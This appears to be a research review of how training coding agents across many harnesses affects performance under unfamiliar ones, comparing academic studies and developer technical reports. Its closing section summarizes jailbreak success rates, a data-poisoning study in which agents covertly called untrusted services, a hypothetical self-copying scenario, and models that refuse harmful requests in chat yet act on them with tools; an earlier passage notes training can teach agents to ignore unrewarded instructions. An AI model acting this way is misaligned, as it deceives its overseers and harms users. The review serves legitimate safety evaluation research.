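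If CHART's fixed pool of 33 prompts failed mainly because the model got too little practice with each prompt, mixtures with more practice per harness should do better. The figures below are approximate and assume an even split.

| Training set | Attempts per harness | Equivalent training steps per harness | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| CHART, fixed pool of 33 prompts | 3,100 | 6 | Less parallel search than before training |
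| Bai and colleagues, balanced 18 | 2,100 | 17 | Large gain over one harness |
| Bai and colleagues, all 243 | 160 | 1 | Worse than the balanced 18 |
| Wei and colleagues, six mixed | 1,600 | 25 | No average gain under OpenClaw |
| Wei and colleagues, six scheduled | 1,600 | 25 | Clear gain under OpenClaw |

Each of CHART's prompts got more attempts than each of the 18 harnesses, but fewer training steps, because CHART used larger batches. The two six-harness runs had similar numbers of attempts and training steps but very different results. Dilution may help explain why 243 harnesses did worse than 18, but it doesn't explain the overall pattern.

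How much practice an agent needs under each harness depends on how well lessons carry over from the others, which depends on how the harnesses differ. When only tool names or server details change, the same behavior remains useful, so what the agent learns under one harness applies under the rest. But CHART's prompts differ in whether they ask for parallel search, so practice with one kind may help little with the other.

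Training on the 18 harnesses may also have taught the agent new habits. Some of them make the agent plan and check its progress, and it may have kept doing so in harnesses that don't require it, much as the model in *Harness-S* kept what it learned with the siblings. When Bai and colleagues had a judge model compare transcripts, the largest improvements were in tracking progress, following the workflow and recovering from errors. Reading observations improved less, although it should have been among the largest improvements if training had mainly taught the agent to ignore irrelevant formatting.

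The results also disagree partly because Zhang and colleagues focused on one habit, while Bai and colleagues measured task success. CHART's small fixed pools look much better when judged by accuracy on held-out prompts, which was 40.6% after training on one prompt and 49.6% after training on three, although the habit was almost absent. Bai and colleagues also found a large gain from one harness to three. The results still conflict for larger sets, because CHART's pool of 33 reached only 33.8%, below the untrained model's 35.8%.

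An experiment could test whether the conflict comes from the kind of variation or from the outcome measured. It would train a model on 18 system prompts, with the other four components fixed, and compare it with a model trained on the balanced 18 harnesses, recording both task success and the rate of one habit, such as checking the work before submitting it. If the prompt-trained model matched the other on success but showed the habit only under some prompts, the choice of outcome would explain most of the conflict. If it also solved fewer tasks, varying prompts would be a weaker form of training than varying the whole harness.

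## What developers report and the case for a fixed harness

Most of the experiments so far used fairly small models and short training runs. Several companies have trained much larger models across many harnesses. Their technical reports are good evidence of what developers do but weaker evidence of the effect of using many harnesses, because a new model usually differs from its predecessor in data, algorithms and computing power as well. A developer could isolate the effect by training a second copy of the model under a single harness and testing both copies under an unfamiliar one. In 2026, Kuaishou, Xiaomi, DeepSeek and Poolside described training with several harnesses, but none reported this comparison.

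### Three kinds of overfitting

Kuaishou's *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* gives a specific account of what can go wrong with a single harness. A model may overfit to one call format, so that more of its calls fail to parse under another protocol. It may overfit to the structure of the context, and do worse when a harness arranges the history in a different order. It may also overfit to the control flow, which is the reliance on stopping conditions and prompts to reflect described earlier. Kuaishou varies one feature of the harness to counter each problem:

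| Overfitting to | What Kuaishou varies |
|---|---|
| Call format | Structured function calls, code blocks in ordinary text, tagged text |
| Context structure | Full history, a sliding window, summaries, different ways of shortening observations |
| Control flow | A minimal loop, or explicit planning and self-reflection |

The report gives no failure rates for any of the three. Other experiments support the first most clearly, since OpenCode couldn't read most of SWE-Lego's calls. The second has much less evidence behind it, because the studies described earlier changed context management only after training.

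For reinforcement learning, Kuaishou uses one white-box harness, mini-swe-agent, and several black-box ones, including Claude Code, Codex, OpenClaw and OpenHands. Mini-swe-agent is simple, which gives a clean training signal. The black-box harnesses often compress or reorganize the history, which teaches the model to work with incomplete information.

Kuaishou also randomizes tool names, argument conventions, output formats and prompt templates when it prepares training data. The same task can run under many versions of a harness because the score depends on tests of the finished code. Some runs include deliberate faults, such as missing dependencies, temporary command failures and truncated output. Lv and colleagues found that models trained only on successful runs made little use of error messages, and training with these faults may help with that.

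The method's judge model could work against its other parts. The judge adds rewards for good working habits, using criteria drawn from an analysis of common failures, including overuse of bash in place of specialized code tools. Avoiding bash makes sense in Claude Code, but bash is the only tool in mini-swe-agent. Unless the judge accounts for the harness, its rewards could teach a habit that suits only some harnesses.

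Kuaishou did most of its own testing in Claude Code, which was also one of the harnesses used in training. The model's high scores therefore don't show whether training with a variety of harnesses helped it in unfamiliar ones.

### Small harnesses instead of finished products

Xiaomi considered training on production harnesses but decided against it. Besides the tight coupling mentioned earlier, *MiMo-V2.6* cites the many instructions in these harnesses that the reward doesn't measure. If a system prompt asks the agent to explain each change but the reward depends only on tests, an agent that skips the explanations gets the same reward, so training can teach it to ignore the prompt.

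Poolside describes a related problem with its Laguna coding models in the *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026). Without explicit training in following instructions, the models tended to fail to follow system-prompt requirements during reinforcement learning. They then earned no reward on over half of the agentic tasks because they had violated a requirement. Poolside responded by adding generated requirements to the system prompts in its supervised data.

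Kuaishou deals with unmeasured behavior by adding rewards, while Xiaomi removes most of the instructions. Xiaomi's "mini-harnesses" all start from the same minimal loop, and trainers can replace the system prompt, tools and context management separately. Xiaomi built different configurations for coding, general office work, visual design and cybersecurity. All attempts in a GRPO group use the same configuration, so differences in reward within the group don't come from the harness. Neither company compares its approach with the other's.

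In one experiment, Xiaomi trained a model under four mini-harnesses and also tested it under three harnesses not used in training (Codex, Claude Code and mini-swe-agent). On DeepSWE v1.1, a benchmark of long software-development tasks, the average success rate under these three rose from about 50% to 66%. The gap between them and the training harnesses also narrowed. These results are encouraging, but the scores could also have risen because the model got better at programming in general.

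Xiaomi repeated the experiment with a 9-billion-parameter model and published the score for each harness. The averages below, calculated from those scores, show the effect of reinforcement learning alone.

| Benchmark | Four training harnesses | Three held-out harnesses |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 62.6 → 66.7 (+4.1) | 61.8 → 64.4 (+2.5) |
| SWE-bench Pro | 45.6 → 47.8 (+2.2) | 42.7 → 44.7 (+2.0) |
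| Xiaomi's internal coding test | 54.4 → 61.8 (+7.4) | 51.3 → 55.2 (+3.9) |

The model improved under every harness on every benchmark, but the gap between training and held-out harnesses widened, most clearly on the internal test, where it grew from 3.1 to 6.6 points. Depending on the benchmark, between half and nearly all of the improvement carried over to the held-out harnesses.

Xiaomi also trained the same 9-billion-parameter starting model under a single harness, which raised its scores on the three benchmarks by 5.1, 3.0 and 8.3 points. This model could have served as a control, but Xiaomi reported no scores for it under Codex, Claude Code or mini-swe-agent. If the two training runs were otherwise similar, those scores would show whether training on four harnesses transfers better than training on one.

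Most of this model's consistency across harnesses came before reinforcement learning. On SWE-bench Verified, the original Qwen3.5-9B scored between 36.4% and 60.6% across the seven harnesses. After supervised fine-tuning on data generated by MiMo, it scored between 58.5% and 65.3%, a spread of 6.8 points. Multi-harness reinforcement learning raised the scores but did not change the spread. Xiaomi breaks down the fine-tuning data by subject but not by harness, so it is unclear whether varied harnesses or better examples evened out the scores.

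### One model under eight configurations

DeepSeek tested a single model more widely. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) reports the model's scores under eight configurations from six harness families, with the same weights, sampling settings and tasks. The second benchmark, Terminal-Bench 2.1, consists of command-line tasks. The last column shows whether the harness appears by name in the report's training curves.

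| Configuration | DeepSWE v1.1 | Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Named in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| mini-swe-agent | 74.2% | 90.3% | No |
| DeepSeek Harness, Minimal | 72.6% | 90.6% | Yes |
| DeepSeek Harness, Standard | 70.5% | 85.8% | Yes |
| Claude Code | 69.8% | 88.0% | Yes |
| DeepSeek Harness, PTC | 67.6% | 85.8% | Yes |
| Pi | 66.2% | 86.1% | Yes |
| Codex | 65.6% | 84.1% | No |
| OpenCode | 65.5% | 85.0% | Yes |

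DeepSeek's own harness has three modes. Minimal offers only bash, Standard offers 26 tools, and in PTC the model writes TypeScript programs that call the tools.

The scores span 8.7 points on DeepSWE and 6.5 on Terminal-Bench, or 12% and 7% of the best score. These shares are much smaller than the 49% to 84% calculated earlier from the tests by Thangarajah and colleagues, though the benchmarks and models differ. The harness still matters in practice, since moving from OpenCode to mini-swe-agent adds slightly more points on DeepSWE than raising the model's reasoning effort from 25 to the maximum of 100, which adds 8.2 points and requires about 2.5 times as many output tokens.

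DeepSeek says this robustness is consistent with the variety of environments, tool schemas and interaction formats in its training data. The inference is reasonable, but the report doesn't compare the model with a version trained on less variety. The model has 552 billion parameters, not counting a separate memory module, and was pretrained on 45 trillion tokens, so its size or general ability could also explain the result.

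The table shows no clear advantage for harnesses named in training. On DeepSWE, those six configurations average 68.7%, and the other two, mini-swe-agent and Codex, average 69.9%. Skills may transfer almost completely between harnesses, but mini-swe-agent is a weak test of this because it closely resembles the Minimal mode, which also offers only bash. Codex is a better test, and the model scored near the bottom there, but it did no better under OpenCode, which was part of training. The final model also learned from more than 40 teacher models, so the harnesses in the training curves may not be the only ones that influenced it.

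DeepSeek also tested four versions of Claude Code. Scores varied little between them, by at most 1.4 points on DeepSWE and 1.1 on Terminal-Bench. However, DeepSeek had trained across several Claude Code versions, and the scores of a model trained on only one might vary more.

DeepSeek also combines harnesses differently from the mixtures described earlier. It trains separate copies of the model under different harnesses or settings, merges their weights, and starts the next round of training from the merged model. Each copy can then train without interference from the other harnesses. DeepSeek reports that merging improved both performance and token use, but it doesn't compare this method with one long run on a mixture.

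### Training in the harness that customers use

Poolside uses several harnesses for imitation but only one for reinforcement learning. Each pass through its supervised data covers roughly 40 billion tokens, of which 1.3 billion (about 3%) come from runs in harnesses such as OpenHands, OpenCode and mini-swe-agent. Poolside kept each harness's distinctive features in these runs, such as planning steps, reminders, subagents and shortened histories. It says this variety improved generalization in internal tests but gives no figures.

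Poolside runs reinforcement learning in the same harness it ships to customers, with the same tools, chat template and control loop, so changes to the product also change the training.

This approach avoids easily overlooked mismatches between the training and production formats. Poolside warns that even a missing newline or an extra space can significantly reduce performance, so after every model reply in training it checks that the production template would produce exactly the same text. A company can practically do this for a harness it controls, but doing it for a dozen products that other companies update is much harder.

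Other harnesses can also introduce errors into the training data. Models read and write tokens, which are short pieces of text, but a harness usually passes along ordinary text. When the training system converts that text back into tokens, it may split it differently than the model did. Kuaishou found such differences in about 40% of its samples with around 200 turns. It fixed the problem by changing how it sent requests to the model, so the problem doesn't rule out using several harnesses, but developers do have to find and fix it.

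A fixed harness also lets the model practice with features that other harnesses lack. In DeepSeek's Agent Team mode, for example, a lead agent can create teammates, send them messages and assign work on a shared task board. DeepSeek trained the model for this mode by rewarding delegation and communication and penalizing slow coordination.

Poolside trains with a single harness last, which may be a weakness. In CHART, the search habit carried over poorly to held-out prompts when the researchers stopped rotating prompts early. That experiment tested one habit, so it doesn't show that Poolside's models lost what they learned from other harnesses. Testing the models under OpenCode before and after reinforcement learning would show whether they did.

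### A harness that makes new tasks familiar

Another argument for a fixed harness doesn't depend on product engineering. Zhang, Chakraborty and Khattab (2026), in *Language model harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers*, argue that a good harness can break an unfamiliar task into pieces the model already knows how to handle. Most agent harnesses show the model its full history on every turn, so a longer task gives the model a longer and less familiar input, even when every step is easy.

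Their preferred harness, the Recursive Language Model (RLM), keeps the long text outside the main model's context. The main model writes a program that divides the text, sends the pieces to other model calls and combines the answers. Suppose the task is to count how many questions in a long file are about places, and each call reads 4,000 tokens. A file of 32,000 tokens needs 8 calls and a file of 256,000 needs 64. The program is the same for both files, and each call looks like one the model has handled before.

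Zhang, Chakraborty and Khattab used GRPO to train Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct on short versions of six tasks and tested it on versions 2 to 64 times longer. They compared the RLM with Pi, with a code environment without calls to other models, and with the model alone. In training, the model often earned more reward alone than with a harness, but it improved much less on the long tasks. With the RLM, performance on long tasks rose roughly in step with performance on short ones. The code environment also did well when a program could find the answer, but not when each piece of text required judgment.

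After training under the RLM to find documents with similar writing styles, the model also became better at finding analogous mathematics problems. Another model, RLM-27B, was trained on synthetic versions of individual steps. On a set of difficult benchmarks, it scored 26.9% higher on average than the original Qwen3.8-27B in the same harness and used about half as many tokens.

These results concern transfer between tasks within the same harness. The trained model learns to rely on calls to other models, so it would lose part of its method in a harness without them. The small Hanabi model depended on its harness in a similar way. This dependence is harmless if the model is always used with its harness.

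The argument also depends on choosing a good harness. Under Pi, the model learned strategies that didn't work well on longer inputs, such as reading fixed portions of the data or writing out long lists by hand. The comparison between Pi and the RLM isn't perfectly controlled, because training updated both the main agent and its subagents under Pi but only the main model under the RLM.

Dividing a task also doesn't remove the need for reliable calls. If each call is correct 98% of the time and the final answer needs every call to be correct, the answer will be correct about 85% of the time with 8 calls and about 27% with 64. On one task where it could be checked, accuracy on the pieces was similarly high for short and long inputs, but errors can still accumulate on tasks that tolerate no mistakes.

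### When specialization is worth it

Whether to specialize depends on how much the model gains in its home harness, how much it loses elsewhere and how often people use it elsewhere. If specialization adds *g* points at home and costs *l* points elsewhere, and a share *s* of use takes place elsewhere, it raises the average score only when

(1 − *s*)*g* > *sl*, or *s* < *g*/(*g* + *l*).

In the main experiment by Bai and colleagues, specializing in the base harness raised the score by 0.19 points in that harness and lowered it by 3.6 under Claude Code, so it would improve overall performance only if less than about 5% of use were under Claude Code. But the 0.19-point gain may be noise, and the base harness was simple. A product with subagents, planning and memory might offer a model much more to learn. If the gain were 5 points and the loss stayed the same, specialization would improve overall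 performance as long as less than about 58% of use were under Claude Code.

Developers rarely publish how much a model improves under the harness it was trained with. Xiaomi's single-harness model improved by about a point more than its multi-harness model, whose gain is averaged over the four training harnesses. This is a rough estimate because the scores may come from different harnesses.

The share of use elsewhere also includes use in future versions of the home harness. A company that sells a hosted agent can keep this share low by testing each update, retraining when necessary, and delaying updates that lower the model's performance. A company that releases weights can't control which harness, or which version of it, people use. Poolside is in both positions because it trains for its own product but has also released Laguna XS.2 under a license that lets anyone run it in any harness.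 Its mixture of varied supervised data and specialized reinforcement learning may suit both uses, but it is hard to tell without scores from other harnesses.

Harness adapters could let a developer offer both a general model and versions specialized for particular harnesses. An adapter is a small set of extra weights that a developer trains while leaving the main model unchanged. The developer could train the main model on varied harnesses and add an adapter for each popular product. Users of other harnesses would run the main model without an adapter, so specialization wouldn't make it perform worse for them. The developer would still have to retrain an adapter whenever its harness changed enough to make the adapter less effective.

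## How released models perform when only the harness changes

Anyone can run a released model under several harnesses, but usually only its developer knows which harnesses the model was trained on. Outside tests can therefore measure how much changing the harness affects performance, but they can't directly measure whether the model depends on a harness from its training. Most of these tests show small differences in success, but some show large ones.

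### Small averages and wide intervals

In *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, Vats and Golev (2026) ran two models on 50 command-line tasks under Goose, OpenCode and the OpenHands SDK. Depending on the harness, Qwen 3.6 Plus solved 48% to 50% of the tasks and MiniMax M2.5 solved 38% to 46%. The largest difference between harnesses was 8 points, or four tasks, with a 95% interval from 0 to 18 points. Results may differ more when the harnesses are used as shipped, because Vats and Golev gave all three nearly the same system prompt and the same written advice on skills such as debugging.

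For Qwen, tokens per solved task ranged from 28,000 under Goose to 1.1 million under OpenCode, a difference of about 40 times. Part of this gap may come from how the harnesses count tokens. Goose's figure works out to about 750 tokens per turn, which seems too low for a harness that loads a file tree at the start and then adds to its history.

*Harness or Model?* (Arjmandi, 2026) compared developers' own harnesses with a neutral one, deepagents, on 80 programming tasks. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 1.25 points lower under Anthropic's harness than under deepagents, with a 95% interval from −10.0 to +7.5. GPT-5.5 scored 1.25 points higher under OpenAI's harness, with an interval from −4.4 to +6.9.

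These results don't show that the harness has no effect. The Opus interval is consistent with the native harness lowering the score by 10 points or raising it by 7, and either would matter to a customer. To show that two harnesses are roughly equal, researchers have to set a margin, such as 5 points, and collect enough data for the whole interval to fit inside it. Neither interval here fits within 5 points of zero. The 80 tasks also aren't a random sample of Arjmandi's 256. They include all 24 tasks on which the two native pairings had disagreed in a screening round, so such tasks make up 30% of the final set, compared with 9% of the original.

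An average near zero can also hide effects that cancel out. Under Anthropic's harness, Opus scored 9.0 points lower on the 61 repository tasks and 23.7 points higher on the 19 contest problems. Weighted by the number of tasks, these give

(61/80) × (−9.0) + (19/80) × 23.7 ≈ −1.2,

which matches the overall difference apart from rounding. In a set with equal numbers of each kind, the native harness would have led by about 7 points. Arjmandi chose this split after seeing the results, and 19 problems are few, so the pattern needs replication. GPT-5.5 solved every contest problem under both harnesses, so it couldn't show the same reversal.

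Speed may also have affected the scores. With Opus, 32 of 160 runs under deepagents hit the 20-minute limit, compared with one under Anthropic's harness. Eleven of the 32 had already produced a correct patch, but some of the others might have succeeded with more time.

### Comparing a new harness with a rerun

In *What Does a Harness Buy?*, Liu and Han (2026) tested seven models under Claude Code, mini-swe-agent and OpenCode on SWE-bench Verified. They used reruns as a baseline because an agent's results vary even with the same model and harness. On the 45 hardest tasks, rerunning the same harness changed the outcome of 13% of tasks at the median. Switching harnesses also changed 13%, while switching models changed 26%.

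For four of the models, Liu and Han also used a larger set of 445 tasks. Eight of the twelve differences between harnesses had 90% intervals entirely within 5 points of zero. Averaged over the four models, Claude Code and mini-swe-agent differed by 0.2 points, with an interval from −0.9 to +1.2. This is evidence that the two harnesses perform about equally well on average, though it applies only to these models and this kind of task.

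Some models' scores still varied considerably between harnesses. Qwen3.8-27B scored 8 to 9 points lower under OpenCode than under the other two harnesses. In 34 of its OpenCode runs, the model's reply hit a length limit and OpenCode didn't prompt it to continue, and 33 of those runs failed. When Liu and Han raised the limit on the affected tasks, successes rose from 86 to 99 out of 146 attempts, which suggests the limit caused part of the loss. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash scored 14 points higher under OpenCode than under mini-swe-agent on the hardest tasks, but its scores under the two harnesses were less than 2 points apart on the larger set.

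For some models, cost varied more between harnesses than success did. The most expensive harness cost three to four times as much as the cheapest with GLM-5.3-Flash, but only 8% more with Claude Opus 5.5. Claude Code sends about 16,600 tokens of instructions and tool definitions with every step, compared with about 800 for mini-swe-agent. A harness that sends fewer tokens per step can still cost more if the model takes more steps in it, as DeepSeek-V4-Flash did in mini-swe-agent.

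### Large differences between strong models

*Finding the Right Fit* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) found much larger effects with other harnesses. It tested five models under four harnesses on three benchmarks, and also ran Claude in Claude Code and GPT in Codex. The table shows the share of 63 difficult command-line tasks from Terminal-Bench 4 that each model solved.

| Model | OpenHands | DeepSeek Harness | Pi | openJiuwen | Claude Code or Codex |
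|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 57.1% | 34.9% | 30.2% | 41.3% | 49.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 49.2% | 52.4% | 60.3% | 54.0% | 55.6% |
| GLM-5.3 | 41.3% | 42.9% | 31.7% | 41.3% | not tested |
| Kimi K3 | 11.1% | 17.5% | 11.1% | 28.6% | not tested |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 3.2% | 9.5% | 6.3% | 7.9% | not tested |

Claude scored 8 points higher than GPT under OpenHands and 30 points lower under Pi. Li and colleagues didn't systematically repeat these runs, but Claude's drop from 36 solved tasks to 19 is about three standard errors, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

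The transcripts suggest that some of the failures had mechanical causes. Pi's shell has no default time limit, and 34 runs across two benchmarks got stuck in a final command that never returned. GPT usually set its own time limits under Pi. OpenHands stops an agent that repeats a failing action, which ended 55 runs. In 48 of them, Kimi kept sending an edit call without its required content. In one task, OpenHands stopped Kimi after it had finished its design but before it had written any code. The same design passed under Pi and openJiuwen.

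The missing time limit could expose a model's dependence on its training harness. If that harness always stopped slow commands, the model had no need to learn to stop them itself. But GPT sets its own limits even though the other harnesses in the study, presumably including Codex, limit commands by default. The difference between models may come from their training or from how cautious they are in general.

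### A better harness or a familiar one

A model may do best in its developer's harness because training made the harness familiar or because the harness is better. This confound affects much of the evidence for a native advantage. Scale AI's *SWE Atlas is Complete* reports that models do 1.5 to 2 times as much searching and execution in their native harnesses as in a generic one, and score noticeably higher. But a good harness could lead any model to do that extra work.

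Gundlach, Brown and colleagues found a similar pattern in the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which covers 18 models on several benchmarks. Claude models did exceptionally well in Claude Code on CORE-Bench Hard, a test of reproducing scientific results from published code. They speculate that Anthropic may benefit from training its models and developing its harness together, but say their data can't establish this. The comparison doesn't include other companies' models in Claude Code.

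In the same data, switching from the leaderboard's general-purpose harness to a specialized one made models cheaper and more accurate on ScienceAgentBench, which suggests that the specialized harness is better. On GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants, a similar switch helped some models and hurt others, which differences in harness quality alone can't explain. Across all the benchmarks, harnesses explained more of the variation in performance than models did, after accounting for price and benchmark. But most of the specialized harnesses ran on a single benchmark, and most comparisons used the same general-purpose baseline, so this result may not apply to other harnesses.

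A model's advantage in its native harness can also come from instructions. In *ClawsBench* (2026), a test of office tasks, four models scored 2 to 29 points higher in their native harnesses than in OpenClaw. Adding written skills and an extra prompt to both harnesses reduced the advantage to between 1 and 6 points without retraining the models. The native harnesses may have had better built-in guidance, or the models may have needed guidance only where the tools were unfamiliar.

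### A crossed design

A crossed design runs each developer's model in both developers' harnesses. *MedicalHarness* gives a way to separate the effects, by dividing each score into

*y* = *μ* + *α*ₘ + *β*ₕ + *γ*ₘₕ + *ε*,

where *μ* is the overall mean, *α* the strength of the model, *β* the quality of the harness across models, *γ* the effect of a particular pairing, and *ε* the variation between reruns. A harness that is simply better raises *β*. A harness that suits only one model raises *γ* for that pairing.

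Suppose model A scores 60% in its own harness and 50% in B's, while model B scores 56% in A's harness and 52% in its own. A's harness is better for both models, by 10 points for one and 4 for the other, or 7 on average. The average home advantage is half the difference between those two gaps:

[(60 − 50) − (56 − 52)] / 2 = 3 points.

Model strength and general harness quality both cancel out. Comparing each model only with itself would have given A a home advantage of 10 points and B a home disadvantage of 4.

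The remaining 3 points may still have causes other than familiarity. A's developer may have designed the harness around the model's existing habits, or the harness may parse B's calls badly. The best test would compare checkpoints from before and after training in a particular harness, but usually only developers have these. Outsiders could rename the tools in A's harness without changing their functions or descriptions. If A relied on familiar names, its score should fall more than B's.

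Two of the studies already allow a partial version of this comparison. Li and colleagues ran all five models in DeepSeek Harness, which comes from the developer of DeepSeek V4 Pro. The table below, calculated from their scores, compares each model's result in that harness with its average under OpenHands, Pi and openJiuwen. The other two benchmarks are TUA-Bench, which covers general terminal use, and ALE-CLI, which covers professional work.

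| Benchmark | DeepSeek V4 Pro's gain in DeepSeek Harness | Average gain of the other four models | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| TUA-Bench | −7 points | −2 points | −5 points |
| ALE-CLI | −9 points | −6 points | −3 points |
| Terminal-Bench 4 | +4 points | −1 point | +5 points |

DeepSeek's model does not consistently perform better in its home harness. The Terminal-Bench result depends on very few tasks, since the model solved only six of the 63 in that harness.

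Liu and Han's larger task set gives a similar result for Claude Code. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 2.0 points higher in Claude Code than in mini-swe-agent, while the other three models scored 0.5 points lower on average, which implies a home advantage of about 2.5 points. But compared with OpenCode, Opus gained 1.8 points in Claude Code and the others gained 3.5, a home disadvantage of 1.7 points. Neither the advantage nor the disadvantage is clearly different from zero. The other models may also be well adapted to Claude Code, since DeepSeek trained V4.1-Flash in it.

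Liu and Han tested this more directly by changing Claude Code itself. Claude Opus 5 stayed within one task of its usual score on the 45 hardest tasks whether they removed the file-editing tools, removed the shell, or used a year-older version of Claude Code. A set this small can miss moderate losses, but a collapse like SWE-Lego's would have been obvious.

### Whether stronger models depend less on their own harness

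The finance-software company Ramp compared models in their native harnesses with the same models in a generic harness that offered only bash. micjm (2026), in *Smart models probably don't need their own harness*, compared the changes with the models' scores on an intelligence index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. Of 13 models, these had the smallest and largest losses:

| Model | Intelligence index | Native harness | Generic harness | Change in points |
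|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 62 | 73.4% | 73.0% | −0.4 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 52 | 67.8% | 71.2% | +3.4 |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 42 | 70.4% | 60.6% | −9.8 |
| Muse Wonder | 41 | 58.6% | 57.8% | −0.8 |
| Grok 4.7 | 35 | 64.4% | 55.4% | −9.0 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 21 | 52.4% | 42.6% | −9.8 |

Across all 13, the index explained about 30% of the variation in losses, with a p-value of 0.051. This suggests a relationship, but GPT-6.1 Terra and Muse Wonder have nearly the same index and very different losses. The two strongest models in the table are both from Anthropic, and two of the three with the largest losses are from OpenAI. The pattern could reflect how each company trains its models, or how much Codex adds compared with Claude Code.

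Comparing models from one company avoids that problem. The Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* tested three versions of GPT-5.4 in Codex and in Terminus-2, a harness with only a command line. The full model scored 4.2 points lower in Terminus-2 than in Codex, the mini version 12.4 points lower and the nano version 14.7 points lower. All three scored between 50.7% and 54.7% in Codex, so higher starting scores don't explain the smaller models' larger drops. This is the best support for the idea that weaker models need their own harness more, though it covers only one model family.

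Other results go the opposite way. In *ClawsBench*, before the researchers supplied any guidance, the native advantage was larger for Claude Opus 4.6 (17 points) than for the smaller Claude Sonnet 4.6 (10 points), and GPT-5.4 had the largest, at 29. In Li and colleagues' Terminal-Bench results, Claude Opus 5 varied most across the four shared harnesses, by 27 points, although it was one of the two strongest models. *HarnessOpt-Bench* (2026), which tests how well models improve other agents' harnesses, found that sensitivity seemed to rise with capability across shared harnesses, but the pattern disappeared when native ones were included. On GAIA, both GPT models did much better in Codex, while two Claude models and Kimi showed little difference.

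It also matters whether a model needs its own harness or just a good one. In *LongHarness Bench* (2026), a test of reasoning over long texts, the best harness raised Qwen3.8-27B from zero without a harness to 38.5%, and GPT-5.6-sol from 60% to 68%. GPT had less room to improve, but it also gained a smaller share of the points it was missing, 20% against Qwen's 38.5%. Gemini 3.8 Flash doesn't fit the trend, since it started at only 10% and gained 17% of the points it was missing.

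Strong models can still benefit from a harness that handles part of the task for them. Rodionov (2026), in *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents*, found that GPT-5.6-sol did better on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games, in a harness that organized its attempts without adding rules or solutions. The agent already knew how to restart failed games, but having a script do it recovered roughly a third to three fifths of the difference between a general harness and the specialized one. Stronger models may therefore depend less on particular tool names or formats but still benefit from other kinds of help.

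### Why small fine-tuned models collapse

For released models, most differences between harnesses are below 10 points, as in DeepSeek's own tests, whereas the fine-tuned models of Peng and colleagues scored 30 to 35 points lower when they had trained on the other harness. The GPT-5.4 results suggest that model size matters, but a model doesn't have to be very large to work consistently across three harnesses. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B is close in size to the model that Peng and colleagues fine-tuned, and its first-run scores in Liu and Han's larger set ranged only from 66.6% to 71.5%.

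Incompatibility between a model's tool calls and the harness explains some of the worst results. Companies that sell access to models have a strong reason to make their models' tool calls work with popular harnesses, while an experimental checkpoint may have no such support. Liu and Han cite a study in which one harness scored 19.1% with a minimal connection to the benchmark and 73.4% with a complete one. That difference is larger than either loss that Peng and colleagues found. Released models can have this problem too, as Kimi's malformed edits show. But parsing failures can't explain every collapse, since OpenSWE-32B's calls were valid.

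Varied training is the most plausible explanation for the rest but also the hardest to check, because few developers publish the mix of harnesses in their training data. Li and colleagues cite one indirect result from Polar, a system that applies reinforcement learning through unmodified harnesses. Training one model through its own developer's harness, Qwen Code, added 0.6 points, while training it through Codex added 22.6. The model may already have learned most of what it needed for Qwen Code, though a low starting score in Codex would also leave more room for improvement.

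Fine-tuning Qwen3.6-35B-A3B on runs from mini-swe-agent alone would separate the effect of model size from that of narrow training. If its score then fell 30 points under OpenHands, its size hadn't prevented the loss from narrow training. Testing released models on unfamiliar interfaces would also require a new harness, since recent models may have trained on Claude Code, OpenCode and mini-swe-agent.

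## Whether safe behaviour carries over between interaction formats

A model can fix bugs equally well under two harnesses and still refuse a harmful request under only one of them. Ordinary task scores don't show this, because most benchmarks contain no reason for an agent to refuse or stop. Developers have often trained and tested models for safety in chat, but the models increasingly work through tools, so it matters whether restraint learned in one format holds in the other.

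### What answers to a questionnaire can establish

Many safety tests describe a situation in a few sentences and ask the model what it would do. In one item from the TrustLLM benchmark, the model is a babysitter who can either keep a child safe or expose the child to something lethal. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young argue that answers to such questions don't establish how an agent built on the same model will act. They apply a standard from psychology called construct validity, under which a questionnaire about extraversion is valid only if high scorers also behave like extraverts. By the same standard, a valid safety questionnaire would require evidence that a model's answers match its behavior under the harnesses people use.

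They compare questionnaires and agents on inputs, outputs, interactions and internal processing. A questionnaire might tell the model that its developer will retire it tomorrow, mention that it could secretly copy itself, and ask whether it would. In their sketch of the agent version, the model gets the same news in a cheerful company email, surrounded by lunch plans, a fire-safety policy and chat about other companies' benchmarks, and has to work out that the email matters. As evidence that inputs affect behavior, they cite studies in which rewording a question slightly, without changing its meaning, changed a model's answers. They also point to jailbreaks, prompts designed to defeat safety training. A model may respond to a jailbreak differently from how it predicted it would.

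Outputs differ because a questionnaire usually offers a few fixed options, whereas an agent can combine many tool calls, each harmless on its own, into a harmful plan. The evidence for this difference is less direct. In one cited study, a model with tools scored 27.3% on a set of questions about time, while similar and larger models without tools scored 3.9% and 0.8%. In another study, a few poisoned training examples made agents covertly take actions such as calling an untrusted service.

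Agents also interact with their surroundings over many turns, while most questionnaires have only one. A jailbreak that escalates gradually over a conversation succeeded 56% of the time against GPT-4, and a later method averaged above 80% within ten iterations. A harness can also affect internal processing by adding memory, plans and prompts to reason. On the Game of 24, an arithmetic puzzle, one simple harness raised a model's success rate from about 7% to as much as 74%.

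Much of this evidence concerns ability. The puzzle result shows that a harness can change what a model manages to do, but it doesn't show that a harness can change what the model is willing to do. Gradual jailbreaks work in ordinary chat, so they expose a weakness of single-turn tests and provide little evidence about tools. Tests of agents also use prompts, so sensitivity to wording is a problem for them too. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young call their evidence preliminary, and it supports the modest conclusion that nobody should assume a model's answers predict its actions without checking. The best check is to give a model the same request in both formats.

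### Refusing in words but not in action

*Behavior Beyond Text* (2026) tested whether five models would act safely with tools on harmful requests they had refused in chat. In chat, the models refused between 44% and 76% of harmful requests. Each model was then given only the requests it had refused, this time with tools available. Leaving out the requests a model accepted in chat means that a generally permissive model doesn't score worse just for being permissive. All five models still made unsafe tool calls on a substantial share of the requests they had refused in chat.

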